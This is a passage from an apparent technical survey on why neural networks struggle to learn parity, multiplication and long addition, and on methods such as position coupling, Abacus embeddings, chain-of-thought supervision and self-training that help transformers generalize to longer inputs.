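Abbe and Sandon later proved a result in the opposite direction. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then there is a network of manageable size, with specially chosen starting weights, that SGD can train to almost the same accuracy. Efficient here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. An efficient program can construct the starting weights without knowing which function in the class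 is the target, and the result still holds with a moderate amount of noise in the gradients.

The network is built so that its weight updates imitate the steps of the other learning algorithm. For parity, this could be the method of solving linear equations. The construction depends on SGD seeing one example at a time, because an average over many examples loses the details of each one. For gradient descent on batches of $m$ examples, with noise of size $\sigma$ added to the gradients, Abbe and Sandon proved

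$$\text{error} \ge \frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m}+\mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $\mathrm{CP}$ is the cross-predictability and $J$ adds up the sizes of the gradient steps that the network would take if all its labels were random. If $J/\sigma$ is 10 and $\mathrm{CP}$ is negligible, a batch of 100 million examples guarantees an error of at least 40%. At $m=1$ the bound is below zero, so it excludes nothing.

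The claim that gradient descent cannot learn parity is therefore false unless it specifies the starting weights, the batch size and the noise. But the special network contains a complete learning algorithm before training begins, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to run an algorithm this way. They conjecture that training from the random starting weights developers use fails on functions that a random network is very unlikely to correlate with.

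### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

These results treat the network as a general function. Transformers have an additional difficulty with parity, which comes from attention. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) describes this difficulty in terms of *average sensitivity*. For a function with yes-or-no answers, this is the number of positions in a string where flipping the bit changes the answer, averaged over all strings. At length 100, the average sensitivity of parity is 100, because every flip changes the answer. For majority it is about 8, because a flip changes the answer only when the string is almost evenly split, and for a function that returns the first bit it is 1.

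When attention averages over $n$ bits, flipping one of them changes the average by an amount proportional to $1/n$. That flip also reverses the parity, so some part of the network must magnify the small difference. Large weights can do this, as can *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the mean from a token's list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is tiny, the division magnifies the remaining differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that for parity, the weights, the magnification from layer normalisation, or both must grow as the input gets longer.

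Magnification also makes the network fragile, because small changes in the weights change how much it magnifies. To measure this fragility, Hahn and Rofin add a random change $\Delta$ of size $\rho$ to the weights $\theta$ and calculate the average squared change in the output,

$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

They proved that for a transformer with outputs $+1$ and $-1$, and inputs that are long enough, $L_{\rho,n}$ is at least about the average sensitivity divided by $n$, however small $\rho$ is, up to a correction term that shrinks quickly as the network gets wider. For parity, the ratio is 1. A network that always output 0 would also have an average squared error of 1, so on very long strings a tiny change to the weights can be as harmful as discarding the learned solution. For majority, the ratio falls toward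 zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the same problem. This is consistent with the small transformer that learned majority at length 11 and was still right at length 301.

A transformer with slightly wrong weights must therefore fail at parity on long enough inputs, as the compounding argument concludes, but for a different reason. It fails because it computes a very sensitive function in one pass. Errors don't carry over from one step to the next, since the transformer has a fixed number of layers.

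Hahn and Rofin tested the theory at string lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each length and function. For parity, the minima that training found became steadily sharper as the strings got longer. For the other three functions (majority, the first bit and the average of all bits), sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly depended on length. In parity runs at length 25, the loss stayed high for a while and then dropped suddenly, just as sharpness rose. The solution occupies a small region of weight space, and the surrounding loss gives little indication of where it is.

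The theorem concerns infinitely long inputs and does not specify the length at which failure begins. It covers *encoders*, transformers in which every token can draw on tokens before and after it, whereas language models use only earlier tokens. It also describes the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, a 2026 follow-up, studies a related link between how many bits a function combines and how strongly the loss curves around its solution. It starts from the idea that combining more bits requires both larger weights and greater curvature.

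### Shortcuts that replace the loop

Transformers did learn parity at fixed lengths in these experiments, so they must compute it without flipping a bit $n$ times. Attention can compute the fraction of ones, and the next layer can convert that fraction into an answer. At length 20 the possible fractions are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on, and the right answer alternates between even and odd. The network can memorise this alternating pattern in its weights instead of carrying out the step-by-step procedure. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* cites earlier work that gives an explicit construction of this kind.

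The stored pattern does not work at other lengths. If a quarter of the bits are ones, the count is 5 at length 20, which is odd, but 10 at length 40, which is even. The same fraction needs a different answer at length 40, and the training data at length 20 does not show what it is.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied *finite automata* in general. These are machines with a fixed number of states that move from state to state as they read their input. The parity program and the flip-flop are both automata with two states. Each input symbol corresponds to a rule that gives the next state for each current state, and two consecutive rules combine into a single rule of the same kind. A transformer can combine neighbouring rules in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for about a thousand symbols, whereas a program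 that reads one symbol at a time would need a thousand steps. For many automata, including parity, the number of layers need not grow with the length of the input.

Such a shortcut gives correct answers up to the length for which it has enough layers and precision. Liu, Ash and colleagues found that trained transformers learn shortcuts that score almost perfectly on strings like those in training. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) summarises that work as finding that the shortcuts generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs. High accuracy at the training length is therefore especially weak evidence that a model without a loop has learned an algorithm, because a shortcut can also produce the right answers.

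### Multiplication in the language models of 2023

Multiplication lies between addition and parity in difficulty. The schoolbook procedure is simple, and some digits of the answer are easy to guess from a few input digits, but others depend on almost all of them. Dziri and colleagues used multiplication as one of three tests of whether language models had learned general procedures. When they asked for products of two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. These figures are now out of date, but the study's methods are still useful.

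The researchers represented each problem as a *computation graph*, which has a node for every digit of the question and every intermediate result, and an arrow from each value to the results computed from it. For $7\times49$, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. The product $7\times9=63$ gives the last digit, 3, and a carry of 6, and $7\times4+6=34$ gives the remaining digits of the answer, 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations. Larger numbers give deeper and wider graphs, and accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to almost zero as the problems grew.

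To rule out too little training as the cause, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the trained sizes but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions that spelled out every operation had the same result. Some networks suddenly begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, which is called *grokking*. To test for this, the researchers continued training for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems.

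The models had learned some reliable patterns. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digit of the product correlates strongly with their first digits. Dziri and colleagues predicted such patterns by calculating how much a few digits of the question reduce the uncertainty about a digit of the answer,

$$\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer digit $Y$ and $H(Y\mid X)$ is what remains once the question digits $X$ are known. The models did learn the patterns with high values, which let them get parts of an answer right without carrying out the multiplication.

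Dziri and colleagues also compared the computation graphs of test problems with the training data. When a model answered correctly, the chains of operations leading to its intermediate results had appeared in training significantly more often than when it answered wrongly. They conclude that the models match pieces of familiar computations rather than apply a general procedure. But this evidence is a correlation. Pieces that occur often may also be easier, for instance because they contain many zeros, and a model with a noisy general procedure would do better on easy pieces too.

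In written solutions, errors spread through the graph. The researchers counted a *local error* when a model computed a wrong result from correct inputs, and a *propagation error* when it computed correctly from wrong inputs. Almost every node in the first layers of the graph was fully correct, but the share fell sharply toward zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. This pattern is consistent with a model that hasn't learned the procedure, but also with one that knows every operation and occasionally makes random mistakes.

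Some of the model's correct answers are harder to explain by slips alone. On problems with a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after a written solution with at least one error. These answers did not depend on the steps as they should have. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised frequent products from its earlier training data.

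Dziri and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for exponential decay, using the two-state process from the discussion of recovery from mistakes. They assumed that every step has a fixed chance of failing and that recovery is much rarer than failure. The second assumption is plausible for multiplication but not for every task.

### Why the middle digits are hard

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside small models to find out where training goes wrong. They trained two-layer transformers from random weights on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with digits written from right to left. With standard training, the models got about 1% of whole answers right, on training problems as well as new ones. A 12-layer model did no better. The models therefore failed to learn the training task itself, even before any question of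 generalizing to longer numbers.

Number the digits of the factors $a$ and $b$ from the right, starting at 0. Digit $k$ of the product is

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j,$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous column and "mod 10" keeps only the last digit. Column 0 contains a single product and column 3 contains four, as well as a carry that depends on the columns before it.

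The middle columns resemble parity. Suppose every digit of the factors is random, and a learner tries to predict the last digit of $s_3$ by adding some of the four products and treating the others as zero.

| Products included | Chance of the right last digit |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 10.7% |
| 1 of 4 | 11.6% |
| 2 of 4 | 14.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 27% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% |

A learner starting from nothing gains less than one percentage point from its first correct product and most of the reward from its last. Unlike parity, multiplication gives a little reward for partial progress, but other influences on the gradient can easily obscure it.

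The order of learning in the experiments matched this. The model quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between. Only those four still produced an error, so the gradient came entirely from them, yet the loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum in which the model lacks the necessary connections between distant digits. When they changed one digit of a factor and measured the effect on the answer, some early digits had no influence on the middle of the product.

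Two other ways of training the same small network succeeded. In one, *implicit chain of thought*, the training examples at first contained every intermediate product and running sum, and the researchers removed a few tokens of this working after each pass through the data. By the end, the examples contained only the question and the answer, and the network solved all 1,000 new problems. Its first layer used attention to pick out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions in the text. Its second layer retrieved the pairs needed for each digit of the answer.

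The other method kept the ordinary examples and added a second loss, which measured how well a linear formula could predict the value $s_k+r_{k-1}$ from the output of two attention heads at each digit of the answer. This value determines both the current digit and the next carry. With this loss, the network reached 99% accuracy. The architecture could therefore express the solution, and gradient descent could find it when the loss included an intermediate result.

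Bai and colleagues needed to know the algorithm already to add the signal, which they say applies only to this task. They tested only four-digit numbers, so their results do not show that a model trained by either method could multiply longer ones. Standard training does not always do as badly. Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion weights that Yang and colleagues (2023) trained on multiplication, and its accuracy levelled off at about 95%.

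*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the way the problem is written, arguing that digits that interact are far apart only because the text puts them in a single row. If the products of all pairs of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each operation involves neighbouring cells, and a network that repeats one local operation needs only 321 weights. The layout and the repetition supply much of the algorithm, as the design of the 280-weight network for logical expressions did.

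### Errors like those of an approximation

Training may reach a good score without following anything like the schoolbook method. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) tracked small transformers as they trained on several arithmetic tasks. When the task was to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the models learned the units digit early, while accuracy also spread from the leading digits rightward. The schoolbook method starts with the units and moves left, because each carry depends on the digits to its right.

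The pattern was clearer when the models added four numbers below 1,000. They learned the thousands first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units, even when they had to write the answer from right to left. Zhao and colleagues also found that the differences between the wrong answers and the right ones followed an approximately bell-shaped curve around zero, which narrowed as training continued. The models behaved as if they first estimated the size of the sum and then refined the estimate. Part of this follows from the order of learning, since a model that gets the thousands and hundreds right is off by less than 100. The researchers consider the bell shape a stronger pattern than the order alone would suggest.

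Their explanation is again about partial credit. A large hundreds digit in one of the numbers makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely, so the two correlate. The units digit of the sum doesn't correlate with any single digit of the question, because the other three units digits are random and make every result equally likely. But a correlation appears once the model has learned how much the units column carries into the tens. For example, if the carry is 0 and one of the four units digits is 9, the other three must be 0 and the sum ends in 9. Gradient descent can therefore learn the larger digits first and use them to learn the smaller ones.

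To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random one. The models failed to learn any of the other digits. Even after hundreds of thousands of steps, their error rates stayed near 90%, the rate for random guessing. The same happened when the answers were correct but the loss ignored the thousands digit, so noisy labels were not the cause. With answers written from left to right, randomizing the hundreds digit had a weaker effect. The models still learned the tens and units digits but took about five times as long.

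Larger models with up to 100 million weights learned the digits in the same order, as did a language model with a billion weights already trained on ordinary text. The order of learning does not by itself determine what the finished network computes, because a network could in principle approximate first and find an exact rule later. But the order does show which correlations the gradient follows during training. By following them, the network first learns estimates that are good enough for numbers of the trained size, and there is no obvious way to extend an estimate of a sum's overall size to longer numbers.

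### What supervised intermediate steps change

If the trouble is that partial progress earns no credit, the developer can provide some by including intermediate results in the training data. For parity, the natural choice is a running total. Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th bit and $t_i$ the parity of the first $i$ bits, with $t_0=0$. Then

$$t_i = t_{i-1} \oplus x_i,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. For the string 1011 the model writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last of these is the answer.

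With a running total, each step is a parity of two bits. A learner that does not know which two bits matter has to distinguish 435 pairs in a string of 30, compared with about a billion subsets in the original task. Each step's sensitivity also stays fixed as the string grows, because each new total depends on only two values. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, transformers trained with a running total had flat minima, and sharpness hardly increased even at lengths of around 300.

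Supervising intermediate results can help in the same way even without written steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks $k$ images of slanted lines and asked for the parity of the number of lines sloping downward. Networks trained only on the final answer learned the task with one or two images but failed completely with three. Adding a loss for the slope of each line let the networks learn even with four images, in an eighth of the training steps. The extra loss gave the part of the network that processes the images a useful gradient. Without it, the gradient's signal with three or more images was tiny compared with the noise.

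Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved a version of this for chains of thought in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. They studied a one-layer transformer learning the parity of $k$ unknown positions. Without intermediate supervision, any finite-precision gradient method needs a great many steps. If the loss includes the intermediate parities and training uses teacher forcing, a single gradient update is enough. The model can also learn efficiently without teacher forcing if training uses extra data to check whether the intermediate results are consistent.

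*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tries to say more broadly which tasks need such help. It defines the *globality degree* of a task as the smallest number of input tokens needed, along with the frequency of each token in the whole input, to predict the answer noticeably better than chance. The frequencies are included because attention can easily compute them. The paper argues that if the globality degree grows with the length of the input, an ordinary transformer with random starting weights cannot learn the task efficiently. This limit is called the *globality barrier*. The evidence is a mix of experiments and proofs that need additional assumptions.

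The parity of a hidden half of the positions is a clear example, since seeing all but one of those positions still gives no better than an even chance of getting the answer right. The parity of the whole string has a globality degree of zero, because the number of ones determines it. This fits the finding that transformers can learn whole-string parity at a fixed length. The measure only concerns whether a task can be learned at all, not whether the learned solution extends to longer inputs.

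Abbe, Bengio and colleagues found that giving a model room for intermediate tokens does not overcome the barrier if the model is not trained on what to write there. Training the model on the intermediate steps can overcome it if each step depends on only a few tokens. But some scratchpads that made a task learnable still failed on longer inputs, as GPT-3 did after training on worked multiplications. One possible reason is that what a model learns about absolute positions in training does not apply at a new length.

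Their remedy is an *inductive scratchpad*, in which the model computes each new state from only the question and the previous state. Each step then looks like the steps in training, except that the question is longer. With suitably formatted input, this let models solve some arithmetic problems up to six times as long as those in training.

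## Adding long numbers

Each digit of a sum depends on two digits and a carry, so gradient descent does not have to find a large set of relevant digits all at once, as it does for parity or the middle digits of a product. Since 2015, researchers have reported several networks that add numbers many times longer than any in their training data. Some of these networks fail on sums that random tests almost never contain, and some were the best from many training runs.

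### The Neural GPU

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced a network whose depth grows with the length of its input. The network writes the symbols of a problem into a grid that is four cells wide and as long as the input, with 24 numbers in every cell. It then updates all the cells at once, computing each cell's new values from that cell and its near neighbours, and does this once for every symbol in the input. Every update uses the same weights, about 30,000 in total. A carry can move along the number from cell to cell, and a longer number gets more updates to move it.

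Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, starting with short ones. The best networks made no errors on 2,000-bit sums, a hundred times the training length. An LSTM with attention got 73% of 25-bit sums right and none of the 100-bit ones. The Neural GPU also learned to multiply 2,000-bit numbers without a detected error.

One detail of the design makes exact weights easier to reach. The network's gates use a stretched and clipped version of the usual S-shaped function,

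$$\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ 1.2\,\sigma(x)-0.1)\big),$$

which equals exactly 1 once $x$ passes about 2.4, compared with about 17 for an ordinary gate in 32-bit arithmetic. Kaiser and Sutskever found that the clipping helped slightly.

Each result, however, came from 729 training runs with different settings and random starts. Many of the networks could handle 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few worked without error at 2,000.

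### Carries that random sums do not contain

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) reports that Neural GPUs trained to add got more than 99% of random long sums completely right. However, they often failed when a carry had to pass through many columns.

The extreme case is 99…9 + 1. With a hundred nines, the units column produces a carry and each of the other 99 columns sums to 9, so the carry has to survive all of them. Random numbers hardly ever require this. Two random decimal digits sum to 9 with probability 1/10, so the chance that a given position starts a run of $k$ such pairs is

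$$10^{-k}.$$

A carry passes through a run of columns whose digits each add up to 9 only if the column just to the right of the run produces a carry. Two random digits do this by themselves with probability 0.45. When two random 100-digit numbers are added, a carry passes through six or more such columns in a row about once in 24,000 cases. A test of 1,000 random sums has only a 4% chance of including one.

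In binary, a carry passes through the next $k$ columns with probability $2^{-k}$, so the longest carry in a random 2,000-bit sum typically passes through only about nine columns. Kaiser and Sutskever trained on 10,000 random sums of each length, and the 20-bit sums alone would contain about 50 carries at least that long. Judged by the length of its carries, the 2,000-bit test was therefore hardly harder than the training data, even though its sums were a hundred times as long.

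Price and colleagues found that networks trained to add binary numbers typically failed when a carry had to pass through more than 20 columns. Most networks trained on decimal numbers became unreliable after six columns. Including examples with long carries in the training data helped only up to the training length. The networks then usually got 20-digit carries right but not 30-digit ones.

They also trained a decimal adder from 1,121 different random starts and recorded the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. That length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks. Almost all the others reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. If the rare successes follow a power law, as they seemed to, finding a network that handles 1,000-digit carries would take about 200 million attempts.

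These results could come from a shortcut that tracks a carry only as far as the training data required, like the earlier rule that looks back three columns, or from a carry signal that weakens slightly at every column. The tests do not distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the networks had not learned exact addition.

Price and colleagues found a different kind of failure in multiplication. A network that multiplied random 100-digit numbers with less than 1% error could multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. Networks trained from different random starts failed on different pairs, so averaging several networks removed these failures. Averaging did not help with long carries, which all the networks got wrong.

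*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) made success much less dependent on luck. All the trained networks had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. But a network could fail on every long carry and still have an error rate this low, because so few random inputs contain one.

### How a transformer loses its place

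A transformer can use any earlier token directly, but it has to select the right one. Suppose both numbers have $n$ digits, all numbers are written with the lowest digit first, and the text contains no spaces. Each digit of the answer then comes $n+1$ places after the matching digit of the second number and $2n+2$ places after that of the first. These distances are 4 and 8 for three-digit numbers, and 51 and 102 for fifty-digit numbers. Training on short sums never requires the model to use tokens that far back. If the model has a separate learned vector for each position, the vectors for positions beyond those used in training also keep their random starting values.

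Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, divide addition into finding the right digits and adding them with the carry. The second part has only 200 possible inputs, so they expect most of the difficulty to be in finding the digits. When they trained models on ten-digit sums and tested them on eleven-digit ones, the models often used digits next to the correct ones. Writing each pair of matching digits side by side did not solve the problem, because the models then wrote digits of the answer one place off.

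### Ways to supply the alignment

When a model writes a sum in the usual order, it has to start with the leading digit, which can depend on every column. Reversing the answer puts the units first, so each new digit depends only on two digits of the question and a carry from the previous column. But the model still has to find those two digits. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the reversed-digit models of *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) did not generalize beyond their training length.

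*Index hints*, a method from the earlier work of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, label the digits in the text itself. The sum 42+39=81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. After the model has written b in the answer, it can use attention to find the earlier b's and retrieve the digits that follow them. The labels start at a random point in a fixed sequence of symbols, so even short sums train the model on labels it will need for long ones. But the labels double the length of the text, and the model has to write them correctly too.

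In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) use the positional encoding to align digits. Their *Abacus embeddings* restart the position count at the beginning of every number. Because the numbers are written in reverse, starting with the ones digit, digits with the same place value get the same position. The table shows 42+39=81 in this reversed format.

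| Token | 2 | 4 | + | 9 | 3 | = | 1 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All the units digits now share one position vector and all the tens digits another, so the model can match digits by position. During training, the position count starts at a random number from 1 to 100, so later vectors get some training even though the numbers are short.

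Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, independently developed almost the same method. They give matching digits the same position number, add leading zeros so that both numbers have the same length, and reverse only the answer.

The accuracies below count an answer as right only if every digit is right.

| Method | Longest training numbers | Test length | Accuracy | Runs reported |
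|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints, Zhou and colleagues | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% | best of 10 |
| Index hints, rerun by Cho and colleagues | 30 digits | 70 digits | complete failure | median |
| Abacus embeddings, McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | 100 digits | up to 99% | mean of 3 |
| Position coupling, Cho and colleagues | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% | median of 8 |

The two rows for index hints are not exactly comparable. Zhou and colleagues combined the hints with random position numbers during training and with FIRE, a positional encoding that rescales distances so that those in long texts stay within the range covered in training. Cho and colleagues used simpler encodings.

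The amount of extrapolation depended strongly on the training length. With position coupling, training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and training on up to 20 digits was enough for 135-digit sums. With index hints, training on up to 10 digits gave no extrapolation, and training on up to 30 digits gave extrapolation only to 45 digits.

The results with shared positions also have limits. For every run, Cho and colleagues kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, so long sums influenced the choice of weights even though they played no part in the gradient. Both methods also store a separate vector for each position, and because this table is finite, no weights would let the network add numbers of every length. With a random start of at most 100 and numbers of at most 20 digits, Abacus training reaches positions up to about 120, and McLeish and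 colleagues report success only up to 120 digits. A wider range of random starts raises this limit.

Aligning digits does not help with every kind of length. McLeish and colleagues trained transformers to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. Compared with FIRE embeddings, Abacus embeddings raised accuracy from 55% to 69% on numbers of up to 30 digits, but lowered it from 21% to 10% on lists of up to 30 numbers. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues link the success of such format changes to how short the task's program becomes in RASP-L, a small programming language modelled on transformers.

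### How a trained transformer handles the carry

A transformer with only a few layers can't pass a carry through a hundred columns one by one before it writes anything. It could instead look directly at the nearest lower column that does not sum to 9, since that column decides the carry. If it writes the answer in reverse, lowest digit first, it only has to look back one column, where it can tell from the digit it has already written whether a carry came in.

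Cho and colleagues found evidence of this in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, trained on sums of up to five digits. For each new digit of the answer, one head attended to the two digits of the current column. The other attended to three tokens from the previous column, namely its two digits and the digit already written below them. These three always determine the carry:

- If the two digits sum to 10 or more, there is a carry.
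- If they sum to 8 or less, there is none.
- If they sum to 9, there is a carry when the written digit is 0 and none when it is 9.

In 99…9 + 1, the digits in every column after the ones column add up to 9, so each of these columns produces a carry only if it receives one. The model writes the answer in reverse, starting with the ones digit, and uses the 0 it wrote in one column to determine that the next column receives a carry. The reversed answer thus works as a scratchpad, and writing a definite digit at every step rounds away small errors.

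Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer with two heads and coupled positions can add numbers of up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor}-2$$

digits, where $d$ is how many numbers represent each token. For $d=64$ this is about 8.4 million digits. The attention in the trained model closely resembled the attention in their hand-built one, so gradient descent seems to have found much the same procedure. Attention patterns alone don't prove this, because the layers after attention also have to use the information correctly.

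This way of computing carries also limits the spread of mistakes. A wrong digit affects the next carry only if the two digits above it sum to 9, which happens in one column out of ten. In the other columns, the model can compute the carry without using the digit it wrote.

The errors that Zhou and colleagues observed in 100-digit sums are consistent with this. Outside two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. Errors were spread fairly evenly along the number and were about as common in sums without carries as in sums with them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that lapses of attention like those in the flip-flop task may be responsible. If errors are independent, 95% accuracy at 200 digits corresponds to about one wrong digit in 4,000.

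Zhou and colleagues also drew their numbers at random, so their test, like the early tests of the Neural GPU, rarely checks long carries. Only about four in 1,000 random 100-digit sums contain a carry through four or more columns that each sum to 9. The mechanism that Cho and colleagues describe should handle long carries, but a model without it could score about as high on random sums.

### The same training with different random starts

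Zhou and colleagues called their result fragile. They trained ten models on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly. But according to McLeish and colleagues' summary, accuracy on longer numbers ranged from nearly perfect at 100 digits in the best models to complete failure at 90 digits in the worst.

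The order of the training data also mattered. Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders and found large differences even between runs that started from the same weights, though some starting weights gave good results with almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run, and with some positional encodings it jumped suddenly while accuracy at the trained lengths stayed the same. Training loss therefore did not reliably predict accuracy on longer numbers.

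Changing the size of the network did not remove the variation. A model with 5 million weights reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums, better than one with 268 million. Stronger weight decay made good runs slightly more likely, while heavy dropout made long sums much less accurate.

The variation may come largely from the alignment problem. McLeish and colleagues found their results consistent enough to report the mean of three runs, and Cho and colleagues' 200-digit result is a median. When the encoding already identifies matching digits, training has fewer ways to produce a rule that fits short sums but fails on long ones.

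### Training on the model's own answers

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) has a model produce its own training data for longer sums, instead of building the alignment into the network. This is possible because a model trained on $n$-digit sums often gets sums with $n+1$ digits right.

The researchers first trained a standard transformer with 14 million weights and no positional encoding on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse. The model then answered 50,000 new 17-digit sums, and the researchers added these answers to the training data without checking them. They trained the model further, then repeated the process with 18-digit sums, and so on. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although the researchers had supplied correct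 answers only for sums of up to 16 digits.

The researchers still supplied the longer problems and decided how quickly the length increased. A faster schedule, in which each round covered every length on which accuracy exceeded 99%, reached long numbers in far fewer rounds. But measuring that accuracy required the correct answers, which may not be available outside an experiment.

But the method's performance collapsed after a few rounds when the digits were in the usual order and training began with sums of up to ten digits. Lee and colleagues call this an *error avalanche*, in which wrong answers in one round's training data cause more wrong answers in the next.

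The recursion for errors inside a computation gives a rough model, with training rounds in place of steps. If $\epsilon_r$ is the share of wrong answers in round $r$, then

$$\epsilon_{r+1} \approx L\,\epsilon_r+\delta,$$

where $L$ measures how strongly wrong training answers cause new ones and $\delta$ is the share of errors that would occur anyway because the problems are longer. With $L=1.5$ and $\delta=0.001$, about 11% of the answers are wrong after ten rounds, and practically all of them after sixteen. A filter that removes 90% of the wrong answers reduces the effective $L$ to about 0.15, and the error share then settles near 0.1%.

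Lee and colleagues tested two filters that do not need the correct answers. The first discards answers that are much shorter than the longest in the same batch, since models often drop digits on unfamiliar lengths. With this filter, the model using the usual digit order stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits over 60 rounds. The second filter trains several models from different random starts and keeps an answer only if most of them agree.

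Voting mattered more in multiplication, where the models wrote out intermediate steps. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, five models averaged 31% accuracy, but when at least four agreed on an answer, it was right 93.3% of the time. Voting can't remove a mistake that most of the models share. Without filters, a model trained on products of up to five digits by five digits reached only 13.7% accuracy on six by six after seven rounds. With both filters, it became nearly perfect up to nine by nine after 31 rounds.

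Unlike the linear model, real networks can tolerate some wrong answers in their training data. Lee and colleagues added wrong answers and found that accuracy crashed only above a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Dropped digits and digits that were off by one did more harm than random answers of the right length. This is probably because a network can learn the rule of dropping a digit and apply it to new sums, whereas it has to memorise random answers one by one. The models did memorise earlier mistakes, and their accuracy on those sums got worse with each round, but they could treat the mistakes as exceptions and still add longer numbers correctly.

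### A proof that self-training can extend the length

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proved that a process of this kind can work for a related task. The model receives the value of $x_0$ and a chain of instructions such as $x_1=g_1(x_0)$ and $x_2=g_2(x_1)$. Each action $g$ turns one value into another, for instance by rearranging five objects. The model writes out the value of each variable in turn, as a chain of thought.

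The proof makes several assumptions:

- The network has one layer of softmax attention, one feed-forward layer and no positional encoding.
- The variables and actions in each problem are random, and no variable appears twice in a chain.
- Every instruction is a single unit with its variables and action in fixed places, and the vectors for different symbols are at right angles to each other.
- The vocabulary size $d$ tends to infinity, while the number of actions grows no faster than a power of $\log d$.

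How far the model generalises without self-training depends on the actions. If exactly one action leads from any value to any other, as with rotations of a wheel, a model trained by gradient descent on short chains works on much longer ones. If the actions are all possible rearrangements of a set of objects, the model generalises only to chains a constant factor longer than those it was trained on.

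Self-training helps in the second case. Huang and colleagues prove that the model can solve chains of length $2^{k+1}$ after round $k$, and that each further round of training on its own solutions doubles this length until the chain uses every available variable. Ten rounds are enough for a length of about 2,000 if the vocabulary is sufficiently large. In their experiments, the model first learned from correct solutions of length 5 and then from its own solutions at lengths 10, 20 and 40, which extended the range it could solve.

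The result shows that error avalanches are not inevitable, even without outside checking, but it does not cover addition. Each column of a sum sets the carry to 0, sets it to 1 or leaves it unchanged, and the first two cannot be undone, unlike the rearrangements in the proof. The task in the proof also gives every variable its own name, which helps the model find the right instruction, much as index hints help it find the right digits in addition.

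### Transformers that repeat their layers

A *looped transformer* applies the same layer, or group of layers, several times. McLeish and colleagues trained one with a single layer repeated 16 times on sums of up to 40 digits, using two older ways of handling position. It had about a tenth as many weights as a transformer with 16 separate layers but was more accurate on longer numbers. The design includes *input injection*, which adds the original problem again at every repetition so the network does not have to preserve it through all the layers.

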